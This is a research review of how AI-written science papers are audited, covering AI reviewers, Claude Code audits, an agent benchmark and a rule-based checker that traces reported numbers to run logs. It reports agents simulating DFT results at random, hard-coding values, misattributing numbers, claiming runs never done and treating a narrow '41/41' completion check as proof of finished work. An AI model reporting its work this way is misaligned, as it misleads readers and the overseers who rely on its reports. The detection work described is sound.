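Three language models had already reviewed the Agents4Science submissions, so reviewing can be compared with auditing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewers, which were built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each reviewer scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 also went to a human expert, and the conference accepted 48.

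FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the 54 submissions it audited. Chen and colleagues used a language model to check whether the AI reviews had criticised the same claims, and found that the reviews had criticised only 142 of them (13.8%). The reviews caught about half of the data fabrications and a third of the result fabrications, but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, which were by far the most common type.

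A review got credit for a claim only if it mentioned and criticised that claim, so a reviewer who found the whole evaluation unconvincing would get no credit for the thirty numbers in its main table. The 13.8% therefore understates how often the reviewers were suspicious, but it is a fairer measure of how often they could point out which number was wrong.

The reviews mostly found errors that were visible in the paper itself. Of the 49 reviews that caught at least one flagged claim, 31 pointed to a contradiction within the paper and only two to a mismatch with the code. In an example from Bianchi and colleagues, a reviewer noticed that one paper reported an R² of 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. Close reading won't expose a hard-coded success rate that the paper reports consistently.

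The reviewers also differed greatly in how critical they were. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had picked only the positive results.

The FARS team recruited human experts to review its papers and combined their judgement with an audit of each paper against its source files. The team didn't rely on automated reviewers for these checks because, according to *FARS* (2026), they are not designed to detect nonexistent citations, unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code.

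### The conference's own code audits

Agents4Science also published audits of the submitted code. It calls them "agentic" audits on its *Paper Submissions* page, which links to the full report where there is one. Several reports name Claude Code as the auditor. The reports discuss the code as a whole, list warning signs and assign an overall risk, usually from low to critical, whereas FabScore gives a verdict on every number.

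It is unclear how much the audits affected acceptance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an essay by the team behind one accepted paper, mentions that the paper passed a code audit. But the conference released its decisions on 5 October 2025, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, and two of the published reports are dated 14 October. Bianchi and colleagues describe automatic checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, but they don't mention the code audits or measure their accuracy, so each report has to be judged individually.

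At their best, coding agents trace numbers much as a careful person would. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 53, a study of group opinion among simulated agents, rates the risk as low. Claude Code ran its usual checks and matched the paper's F(6, 273) = 78.68, for a comparison of seven groups, to 78.681736 in the saved notebook output. Two t-tests matched as well. The audit also notes that the folder has no code for the paper's agreement score of 0.85 between two people or models sorting the written answers, so that score can't be verified despite the low risk rating.

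Other submissions gave the auditor little to compare. Submission 291 had result files but no code, and Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for it gives the critical rating. Submission 197 came with working code, but its folder of "raw experiment data" held only web pages listing file names. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on it, the auditor therefore couldn't trace any of the paper's results, such as a median program length of 34.0 lines against 38.0 for the baseline.

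The strongest case of simulated results is submission 295, a paper about using language models to discover catalysts. It reported energies from density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) quotes the lines of code that draw these energies at random, under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration". It rates the submission critical.

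The quoted code suggests that the paper's claim that 82% of candidates were stable is probably not even an accurate report of the simulation, which is a stronger conclusion than the audit draws. The paper counts a candidate as stable if its energy is less than 50 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom above that of the most stable alternative. One function in the code picks this difference uniformly at random between 0 and 200 thousandths, so about 25% of candidates would pass. Another part of the code uses a range in which about half would pass. Neither range is likely to produce 82% in a sample of more than 250 candidates, the number in the paper.

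The same audit flags a value of 0.7229095437628683 in a data file as suspicious because it has so many decimal places. But Python normally prints calculated values at about that length, so the length isn't evidence that the value was made up.

An audit can also miss what a quick run would reveal. Submission 213 describes a small neural network trained to choose between options for the design and operation of office buildings. In Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for the paper, Claude Code noted that the evaluation code uses only the network's last layer and skips the two before it. It concluded that the code would produce wrong results and rated the risk as high. But according to the same audit, the last layer takes 64 numbers as input and the code gives it 14, so the code should stop with an error before it produces any result. Claude Code found a serious bug by reading the code but misjudged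 its effect, and the paper's results can't have come from this version of the code.

### A false alarm about model names

Submission 284 presents BadScientist, a system that writes fabricated papers to test whether language-model reviewers will accept them. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates the submission as high risk. The audit marks two warning signs as critical, and one is a settings file that names the models "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1". According to the audit, these names "do not exist in OpenAI's public API as of January 2025".

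All four models existed by 14 October 2025, the date on the audit. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 7 August, and developers could use GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-5*. The conference had also used GPT-5 as one of its reviewers.

The mention of January 2025 suggests how the mistake arose. A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date and has no later information unless someone supplies it or the model looks it up. Without that information, it can't distinguish the name of a newer product from an invented one. Claude Code seems to have treated its training cutoff as the current date, even though the correct date was at the top of its report. Nothing in the audit indicates that it checked OpenAI's current list of models.

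Other audits also get the date wrong. The report on submission 197 is dated 2024, and Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on submission 157 is dated 15 October 2024, eleven months before the conference's submission deadline. Not every audit makes the mistake about model names, though. The audit of submission 53 treats GPT-4.1-mini as a real model, and the audit of submission 213 repeats the paper's reference to "ChatGPT-5" without objection.

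In the audit of submission 284, the false belief affected other findings. Claude Code counted the paper's mention of GPT-5 as an inconsistency. It also flagged the empty fields for API keys, the passwords that give a program access to a model. It acknowledged that authors normally leave these fields blank when they share code, but wrote that the blank fields and the supposedly nonexistent models together suggested private infrastructure that nobody else could use. It then advised reviewers to ask whether the model names were internal codenames or typos.

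Submission 284 warranted concern even without this mistake. It contained a link to an anonymous website but no results, and it had no code for calculating the acceptance rates in the paper, so the paper's numbers can't be verified. Submission 197 also lacked its results and needed paid access to a model, but it received only a medium rating. The false alarm, the missing analysis code, or both may have contributed to the higher rating for submission 284.

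FabScore could make the same mistake. It instructs its agent to treat a model name that has never existed as experiment fabrication, and a dataset name that has never existed as data fabrication. It exempts names that once existed and have since disappeared, but not names too new for the agent to know. These mistakes could change Chen and colleagues' totals only slightly. Only 66 of the flagged claims fall under the two reasons that cover missing or wrongly named models and datasets, and if all 66 were false alarms, the overall rate would drop from 21.2% to 20.2%.

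## Invented or misattributed: evidence from complete run records

FabScore often lacked the code or logs it needed to settle a claim. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark with much fuller records. Lee, Kim and colleagues had nine AI agents write 135 research papers and released each paper's working directory, including the code, logs and result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used these directories to check whether the agents had invented the wrong numbers in their papers or had attached real results to the wrong experiment. They concluded that most were real results. Their evidence is good for some of these numbers, but others may match the record only by chance.

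### How the benchmark grades a paper

Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 open problems. They proposed follow-ups to their own papers, choosing work that nobody had published as far as they knew. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find where a theory about crossing laser beams in a magnetised plasma stops being accurate.

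Nobody has solved these problems, so there is no correct answer to compare a paper with. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists what a good follow-up would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 used their answers to draft task instructions and rubrics (lists of questions for grading), and the scientists then made 112 edits. One rubric covers the science, and the other has about 18 items per paper on integrity, meaning whether the paper is an honest account of the work.

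The agents' instructions included the integrity rules from the start, such as the rule that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. Many rules apply to only one problem. For a project on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip, a scientist added that the classical predictions used for comparison must come from a separate logged calculation, which the agent must not fit to its own simulation.

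Agents received the original paper with its code and data, could use the internet, had no time limit, and for six of the problems had eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. These agents therefore had less reason than the low-budget agents in MLR-Bench to replace a failed experiment with made-up data.

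OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, with access to the files. An item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it, and a paper passed only if every item did.

### Results by agent

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Each agent wrote 15 papers:

| Agent | Papers that passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the record | Integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
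| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 54.4% |

Many papers failed for more than one reason. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that was never done. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

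Contradictory numbers were far more common in papers by the six agents that never passed. They appeared in 77 (86%) of those agents' papers and in eight (18%) of the other three agents' papers. One of those three, GPT-6 Astra, wrote no papers with this fault.

The papers that passed came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the relationship disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues adjusted for the agent and the problem. The agents that reported badly also tended to run for longer, so long runs don't seem to cause bad reporting. Some of the gap between agents may come from the software around the models, which differed between vendors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, for instance, that an automatic completion check much more often failed to run for some Claude agents than for others.

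GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the others, and its own got the best results. Claude Opus 5.5, a second judge on 30 of the papers, also found the OpenAI agents the most reliable, although it passed twice as many papers overall. Lee and colleagues also compared their judge's verdicts with the scientists' opinions, but they had asked the scientists about the research and its quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs. The comparison therefore can't show how many of the 85 verdicts are right.

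### The effect of requiring every item

With about 18 items per paper, a modest difference in reliability makes a large difference to the pass rate. If items failed independently, an agent that passed 98% of items would pass about 70% of its papers, one that passed 90% would pass 16%, and one that passed 65% would pass about one in 2,000. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 73% and 27% of their papers, somewhat more than if failures were independent, because failures cluster in the same papers. Clustering also explains how GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly fewer items than Claude Opus 5.5 but more papers.

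A score of 0 out of 15 is therefore a poor measure of how badly an agent did. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 both scored zero, although Claude Fable 5 passed two thirds of its items and GLM-5.3 passed just over half.

Lee and colleagues also report results at a lower threshold of 90% of items, which allows one wrong item in most papers. At that threshold, 31 papers pass instead of 21. GPT-6 Astra wrote 13 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote nine each. The other six agents have no passing papers at either threshold.

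Some items neither passed nor clearly failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 469 failures among 2,376 item verdicts, or 20%, but the agents passed about 72% of items on average, so roughly 8% of verdicts were neither. Some papers may have missed a perfect score because the judge gave an undecided or middling verdict.

### A completion check that missed four runs

In one of Claude Fable 5's papers, the agent checked its work repeatedly and still claimed too much. The task was to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing its kernel, a mathematical function central to the method. The agent planned to test four families of kernel with a parameter set to 6 and then to 7, but the script it wrote to launch the experiments included the four families only at 7.

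Much later, the agent wrote a second script to check that every experiment had finished. This script took its list of experiments from the launcher, not the plan. It found 41 results for 41 listed experiments and reported no missing outputs. In its final review, the agent cited "41/41" as proof that no experiments were outstanding, although it had never launched four of the planned runs.

An auditor would have to compare the logs with the plan to find this, because the missing runs left no numbers to compare between the paper and the logs.

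Lee and colleagues found similar overconfidence in 58 of 64 transcripts. They call it lenient self-verification, where an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement. Claude Opus 5 searched the transcripts for examples, and three of the researchers reviewed every verdict. The behaviour appeared in all 52 transcripts from the six agents that never passed, but in only six of the 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample included no transcripts from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

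In another project, Claude Fable 5 developed a faster way to simulate metals. It reported that its method ran 1.6 times as fast as the standard one, taking 190 microseconds per atom and time step instead of 305. Both figures came from real measurements, but the new method had used eight processor threads and the standard one only one. With one thread each, the times were 275.5 and 296.6 microseconds, so the new method was only 8% faster. The agent found and corrected the mistake itself.

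The same agent had set up its paper so that numbers were inserted automatically from the run logs, and it wrote that as a result "paper and evidence cannot drift". The text still contained an explanation of an earlier test that a newer result contradicted. Automatic insertion had updated the numbers but not the sentences around them.

### Failures by type of check

Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the integrity items into families and counted how often each one failed:

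| What the item checks | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses changes to fixed conditions | 32% |
| The agent kept to its stated method | 27% |
| The work the paper claims was carried out | 26% |
| Honest results for the baseline method | 8% |
| No selective reporting | 5% |
| No hard-coded values | 1% |
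| No improper use of external code | 1% |
| New work, not a copy of the published method | 0% |

The 38% failure rate for numbers is consistent with the 85 papers. Each paper had about 2.4 items on traceable numbers, so if each item failed 38% of the time, about two thirds of papers would fail at least one. The actual share with contradictory numbers was 63%.

Most of the failures Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe are small departures from the record. One paper claimed 400 epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten seeds (repeats with different random starting points) when the agent had run nine. A third said every condition used the same schedule, but the schedules differed. A fourth described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied.

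An agent can also report accurate numbers while misdescribing the work behind them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while Claude Fable 5 was helping to write the paper. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but it misdescribed the purpose of one script and wrongly stated that the study lacked a particular test. This is a single incident, but it shows the combination that the two highest failure rates would suggest.

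By Lee and colleagues' count, half of the papers in this benchmark claimed some work that the agent never did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore go too far, for the papers as a whole, in concluding that the typical failure is misattribution, in which the agent did the work and then reported some of it wrongly. Even a paper that reports ten seeds when there were nine has invented a run, though this is a minor invention. Their conclusion is better supported for the numbers alone.

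The 1% for hard-coded values could mean that agents rarely made up results, or that the judge rarely noticed. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce published physics papers, gives some reason to suspect that the judge missed cases. When their simulations ran into errors, some agents filled the output files with hard-coded values, rough approximations or hand-fitted curves, although the instructions prohibited hard-coding. The files had the right format and were hard to tell from real output. Comparison with correct data showed that several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. Into the Unknown has no correct data to compare against, so its judge would have had to find the problem in the code.

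### The 256 labelled numbers

To find out what was wrong with individual numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

They excluded 45 of the numbers, mostly for being settings, such as a tolerance or a threshold, rather than results. Of the other 211, they judged 158 traceable, 47 misattributed ("wrong source") and 6 "not found". So 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed.

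The sample behind these counts deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already certified, so it contains too many traceable ones. Weighting to correct for this lowers the misattributed share of the unsupported numbers to 81%. The weighted results also imply that between a quarter and a third of all the results in these papers were unsupported, at least among the kinds of number sampled.

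Alfaqeeh and colleagues left whole numbers out of the sample because most are counts, years or index numbers. The sample therefore couldn't include errors like the 400 epochs or the ten seeds, which are the kind the judge recorded.

Some of the six absent numbers come from earlier publications, and others appear to be calculations the agent made while writing and never saved. A few have no candidate source.

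The 47 misattributed numbers fall into recurring patterns, including three examples from the introduction to this subject above:

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different test |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline run |
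| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | An error of 0.1437 for a different version of the model |
| Unrelated line | A resource multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not a result | A result of 0.1000 | A configuration value |

A transcript from the benchmark suggests how a single seed's result can end up reported as an average. While working on a chemistry problem, GLM-5.3 noticed that its script had saved every seed's results under the same file name, so each seed had overwritten the one before and only the last remained. An agent that missed this could mistake the last seed's result for an average over all of them.

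The labels are fairly reliable, though both annotators were also authors of the study. They independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%. That figure includes four labels that the first annotator revised after an AI-assisted review found that they broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The true number of unsupported claims may therefore be slightly higher than 53.

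### Matches by chance

In the first four patterns, the number may well have come from the recorded value, since an agent filling in a table can easily copy from the wrong row or file. That is less likely in the last two, because an agent seems to have little reason to report a timing in seconds as a multiplier. The two values more likely match by coincidence, in which case the real origin of the 1.57 is unknown and the agent may have invented it.

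Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own data suggest that chance matches are common. To test their checker, they created false values by adding seven to the last digit of real claims, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 87% of these false values still matched something in the agent's files. Leaving out large data tables reduced this to 72%.

If the agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, between 38 and 46 of them would still have matched some recorded value at those rates, and the annotators could have labelled them "wrong source" under the rules. They gave 47 numbers that label. The comparison is rough, because an invented number might match less often than one deliberately placed near a real result. Even so, the split of 47 to 6 isn't enough on its own to distinguish misattribution from invention.

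The evidence for misattribution has to come from individual matches. It is strong when the reported and recorded values share several digits and the recorded value measures the same quantity in a neighbouring run, as with the fidelity of 0.9992. It is weaker for the error of 0.045, which has only two significant digits and matches a different statistic from a different test.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line. If so, most of the unsupported numbers have a plausible source, and misattribution remains the best explanation for them. But the team doesn't give a count for each pattern, so 81% is better read as an upper estimate. Their published labels would let others separate the plausible sources from the coincidences.

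### Why other studies report fabrication

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. FabScore's instructions classify a real value taken from the wrong run as "result fabrication", so it would probably have counted most of the 47 misattributed numbers as fabricated. Lee and colleagues' category of numbers that contradict the evidence also covers any conflict with the record, whether the agent copied the wrong value or made one up.

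The studies also count different things, so their percentages could all be correct for the same set of papers. The 80% in MLR-Bench is a share of tasks. The 84% in Into the Unknown is a share of papers that failed, including failures that have nothing to do with numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' 81% is a share of the unsupported numbers, which were a minority of the numbers they examined.

The studies still differ in how often they found simulated results. These were common in FabScore's audit and in MLR-Bench, but in Into the Unknown the judge found hard-coded results in only two papers. The newer agents may be less prone to fabricating results, but better working conditions and detailed rules about what to record may also have helped.

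Hand-labelling can't rule out simulated results, because a simulated result counts as traceable if the script saved it. Some of the 158 traceable numbers could be simulated. The annotators checked where each number came from but did not test whether the experiment behind it was sound.

The distinction between fabrication and misattribution matters mainly for deciding what to do, since a reader who relies on the wrong number is misled either way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that fabrication calls for detection and sanctions, while misattribution calls for better record-keeping, such as clearly labeled result files. An agent could also misattribute a number deliberately, by picking a better-looking value from another run. Careless copying should favor the agent's own method about as often as it hurts it, but the labels don't record the direction of each error.

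### Newer models

Both sets of findings come from the same benchmark, which covers computational work in a few sciences and agents that were current in August 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the hand-labelling with newer models or with papers from another benchmark.

The best evidence about the trend comes from comparing successive models within the benchmark. Between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the number of papers with contradictory numbers fell from 14 to 5, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 3 to 0, and the number of papers that passed rose from 6 to 11. But progress wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 5 passed fewer integrity items than the older Claude Opus 4.8.

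## A rule-based checker that links each number to its source

Labelling 256 numbers by hand is feasible, but the papers in Into the Unknown contain many thousands. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that uses fixed rules to search for each number's source. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time, and it lists the best-matching entries in the run record so that a person can check them. The numbers it certifies are nearly always traceable, but most of the numbers it doesn't certify were also traceable, so a negative result doesn't show that a number has no source.

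### Claims and evidence

The checker works on a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text behind the typeset version. It first merges in any separate files and expands macros, because agents often define a result under a short name and insert that name in the text. It then drops the bibliography and extracts numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. It ignores other whole numbers, as in the hand-labelling. It also skips numbers with only one significant digit, such as 0.9, because they match too many unrelated values.

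For each claim, the checker stores the value, the number of decimal places, whether the value is a percentage, and its context. The context is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

The evidence consists of machine-written text files: JSON, JSONL, CSV, TSV, logs, program output and plain text. Every number in these files becomes an evidence entry with a context, made up of the file path and the value's label. In a JSON file, the label is the chain of keys leading to the value. In a CSV file, it is the column header and the first fields of the row. In a log, it is the whole line.

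Code, Markdown notes and the paper itself don't count as evidence, because an agent can type a number into them without running an experiment. The checker initially broke this rule by indexing text copies of the finished papers and their typesetting logs, so a paper could serve as evidence for its own numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed this while labelling their first batch of papers and fixed it before drawing the second.

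The checker also marks an entry as bulk data if it comes from a JSON list of more than 20 numbers, a CSV or JSONL file of more than 200 rows, or a log line with more than ten numbers. Bulk entries can't serve as sources, because a reported average rarely comes straight from raw measurements.

### Matching the value

A recorded value matches a claim if it rounds to the printed number:

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

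Here v is the number in the paper, d is its number of decimal places, and u is the recorded value. The multiplier λ is normally 1, but for percentages the checker also tries 100, so that a recorded fraction can match. The program widens the limit by one part in a billion to allow for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. In the invented image classifier example, the paper gives 87.3% and the result file holds 0.873375. With λ = 100, the difference is 0.0375, which is within the limit of 0.05 for one decimal place, so the values match.

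A simpler auditor would stop here and accept every number that matches something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested such an auditor, it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one set of labelled papers and 95% in another. It also accepted about 88% of the wrong values they had deliberately made from real claims.

When a run record holds many values, an invented number can match one of them by chance. If the record holds 10,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an invented number in that range with four decimal places would match at least one of them about 63% of the time, and one with three decimal places would almost always match. Real results tend to cluster, so a wrong number close to a real one is even more likely to match a recorded value.

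*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) found the same problem in ten code repositories, which held between 3,217 and 579,052 values per paper. It searched for each decimal number, and then for the same number shifted by 2.0, or by 0.37 if it was small. A match counted only if the recorded value's labels shared a word with the text around the number. The search still found matches for 94.8% of the real numbers and 91.2% of the shifted ones, so requiring one shared word is clearly not enough to prevent false matches.

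### The context score

To decide whether a matching entry is the right one, the checker compares the words around the claim with the words that label the entry:

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

C is the set of content words in the claim's context, and E is the set of content words in the entry's label and file path. |C ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets, |C ∪ E| is the number in at least one, and |C| is the number in C. The score s ranges from 0, when the sets share no words, to 1, when they are identical.

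Suppose the 87.3% has six context words: new, method, test, accuracy, image and classifier. The script saved the value under the key `accuracy` in the file `results/new_method/test`, so the entry has five words: results, new, method, test and accuracy. Four words appear in both sets and seven appear in at least one, so the score is 4/√(7 × 6) = 0.62.

A log line about loading times might also match. If it records a delay of 0.873 seconds, the percentage conversion turns that into 87.3. Suppose this line has eight words and shares only "test" with the claim. The combined set then has 13 words, and the score is 1/√(13 × 6) = 0.11.

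The checker scores every matching entry that isn't bulk data and keeps the highest score, S. It can certify the claim only if S reaches a threshold τ, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues set at 0.12. The result file meets this threshold, but the log line doesn't. Dividing by the size of the combined set lowers the scores of long, generic labels, which share a word or two with almost any sentence.

The checker requires words to match exactly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers so that a program can recognise a paraphrase. With the threshold tuned to give the same precision, the embedding version certified 21 of 129 labelled claims, while the original certified 57. They explain that labels in result files depend on exact terms. For example, a key ending in `std` holds a standard deviation, while the same key without that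 ending might hold a mean.

### Decoy values

An entry can also score well by accident, especially if a file holds many similar numbers under similar labels. The checker tests for this with ten decoys, which are false values close to the claim:

v + k × 10⁻ᵈ, where k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10

For a claim of 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The checker gives each decoy the claim's context and finds its best score in the same way. It drops any decoy that doesn't have the same sign as the claim, which in ordinary decimals affects only numbers like 0.10, whose lowest decoy is zero. It then calculates

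p = (1 + n) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of decoys and n is the number that score at least as high as the claim. If no decoy does, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one does, p is 2/11, or about 0.18. The limit, ρ, is 0.1, so a claim passes only if it outscores every decoy. A tie counts against it.

Each claim then gets one of three verdicts:

- certified: S is at least τ and p is at most ρ
- untraced: no entry outside the bulk data matches the value
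- unattributed: at least one such entry matches, but the claim fails the threshold or the decoy test

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe untraced values as those that appear in no result file, but under their formula, values that appear only in bulk data are also untraced.

Two claims from the benchmark illustrate the method. One paper reports a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Two log entries match, and the better match has the key `half_chain_entropy_bits` and the value 0.87487. It scores 0.38 and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim.

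The other claim, the encoder result of 0.1000, matches 24 entries, but none is the result the paper describes. The highest-scoring entry is the configuration setting mentioned earlier. Its score of 0.11 is below the threshold, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed. With one more shared word, the setting would have passed the threshold, and only the decoy test could have stopped the checker from linking the claim to it. The annotator, who hadn't seen these verdicts, judged the entropy traceable and the encoder result misattributed.

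### Precision and recall of the checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed τ and ρ before labelling any results, so all 211 labelled results are a fair test of these settings. The checker certified 85 of them, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the eight held-out papers, which the team drew after development ended, the annotators had judged 27 of the 29 certified results traceable. Certifying every number in the sample would have given a precision of 75%.

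Recall is much lower. The checker certified 78 of the 158 traceable numbers in the sample, but certified numbers were deliberately oversampled. With weighting to correct for this, the checker certifies about a third of traceable numbers and 23% of all results.

Testing each part of the checker separately shows what it contributes. The last column gives the share of 1,351 deliberately wrong values that each rule would certify.

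| Rule | Certified | Of these, traceable | Precision | Wrong values certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 87.4% |
| The value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 71.7% |
| Context score only | 103 | 95 | 92% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 | 87% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 1.3% |

The context score catches misattributed numbers, reducing the unsupported claims that get through from 48 to 8. Adding the decoy test stops only one more and rejects another 17 traceable numbers, so it doesn't seem worth adding based on the labelled claims alone.

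The reason to keep the decoy test is that an agent may also invent numbers. If an agent made up 100 values close to real results, the context score alone would certify about 19 of them and the full checker about one. Very few numbers in the labelled sample lack a matching entry, so it is a poor test of how well the checker catches invented numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that people worried only about misattribution can use the context score alone.

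They also tried two looser settings on the held-out papers. The first dropped the threshold but kept the decoy test, which raised recall from 34% to 51% and lowered precision from 95% to 88%. The second also let one decoy tie with or beat the claim. Recall rose to 55%, but the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified rose to 8.7%.

### Why the checker misses traceable numbers

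Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases, the right entry outscored every decoy but fell just below the threshold. This typically happens when a sentence reports several numbers and so contains many words unrelated to the entry. Suppose a claim has 20 context words and the right entry has only two, both among the 20. Every word in the entry's label matches, but the score is only 2/√(20 × 20) = 0.10.

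In six cases, decoys matched the logs as well as the claim did. Suppose another run of the image classifier reached an accuracy of 0.8752, and the script saved it under the same key in a similar folder. One of the decoys for 87.3 is 87.5, which matches that run and gets the same score as the claim, so p rises to 2/11 and the claim fails, although 87.3% is correct.

In the other 18 cases, a different entry outscored the right one. Usually it was a log line or had a generic key.

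Clearer labels would prevent some of these misses. If the script had saved the accuracy as `test_acc` in the folder `results/run_3`, only "test" would match, because the program treats "acc" and "accuracy" as different words. With the entry's words counted as "results", "run", "test" and "acc", the score would fall from 0.62 to 0.14. Every other run with the same labels would also score 0.14, so the decoy test would probably fail. Changing the formula seems less promising, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried two other ways to score the overlap and neither did better.

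### What "not certified" means

The checker left 31 results in the held-out papers uncertified. The annotator had judged 19 of them traceable, so treating all 31 as false would have been wrong in most cases. In the earlier papers, 61 of 95 uncertified results were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that failure to verify a number is not evidence that it is false, though strictly speaking it is weak evidence. Between a quarter and a third of all results were unsupported. Among uncertified results, the weighted share that was unsupported was 28% in the earlier papers and 43% in the held-out ones. The difference from the overall rate may help a person decide which numbers to check first, but it is far too small to support an accusation. The team recommends sending uncertified numbers to human review, perhaps after a language model has sorted them.

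Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem with a simpler tracer. It looks for every number with at least three decimal places in the logs, and if a table row names a log file, the number has to be in that file. They fixed the rules and ran the tracer on 18 reports that they had confirmed were clean. It traced 287 of 289 numbers, and the other two were also correct. One was 0.425, the midpoint of 0.75 and 0.10, which the script had computed but never printed. The other was 3.542, which the report quoted from an input data file that the tracer didn't search.

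In an earlier set of reports, the tracer flagged a score described as "1.4598 percentage points below" another because the log contained −1.4598. The matching formula above compares signed values, so it would reject that number too.

The tracer raised two false alarms in 289, a far lower rate than the 77% of results left uncertified, but it applies an easier test. It mostly checks that a value is present, which is also true of most misattributed numbers. The 18 reports were clean, so they can't be used to measure how many bad numbers it would catch. Yang and colleagues advise sending its flags to a further audit, and letting them block a report only if the project requires agents to log every derived number.

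Some AI scientist systems act immediately when a number has no match. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blanks out table cells it can't match to a list of measured results. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) goes further and rejects the whole document if a number in the abstract, the results or the experiments section has no match. This strictness is easier to justify when the system compiles the list itself. AutoResearchClaw stores the mean, the standard deviation and the individual runs for each experimental condition, and compares a claim only with values from the same condition. Even so, a correct percentage improvement the agent calculated from two stored means could fail the check.

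### Comparing agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker across the benchmark and got results for 99 of the 135 papers, covering 14,577 claims. Most of the others had result files that were too large to store or to process in time. On average, the checker certified 76% of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. For each of the other seven agents, it certified between 8% and 17%.

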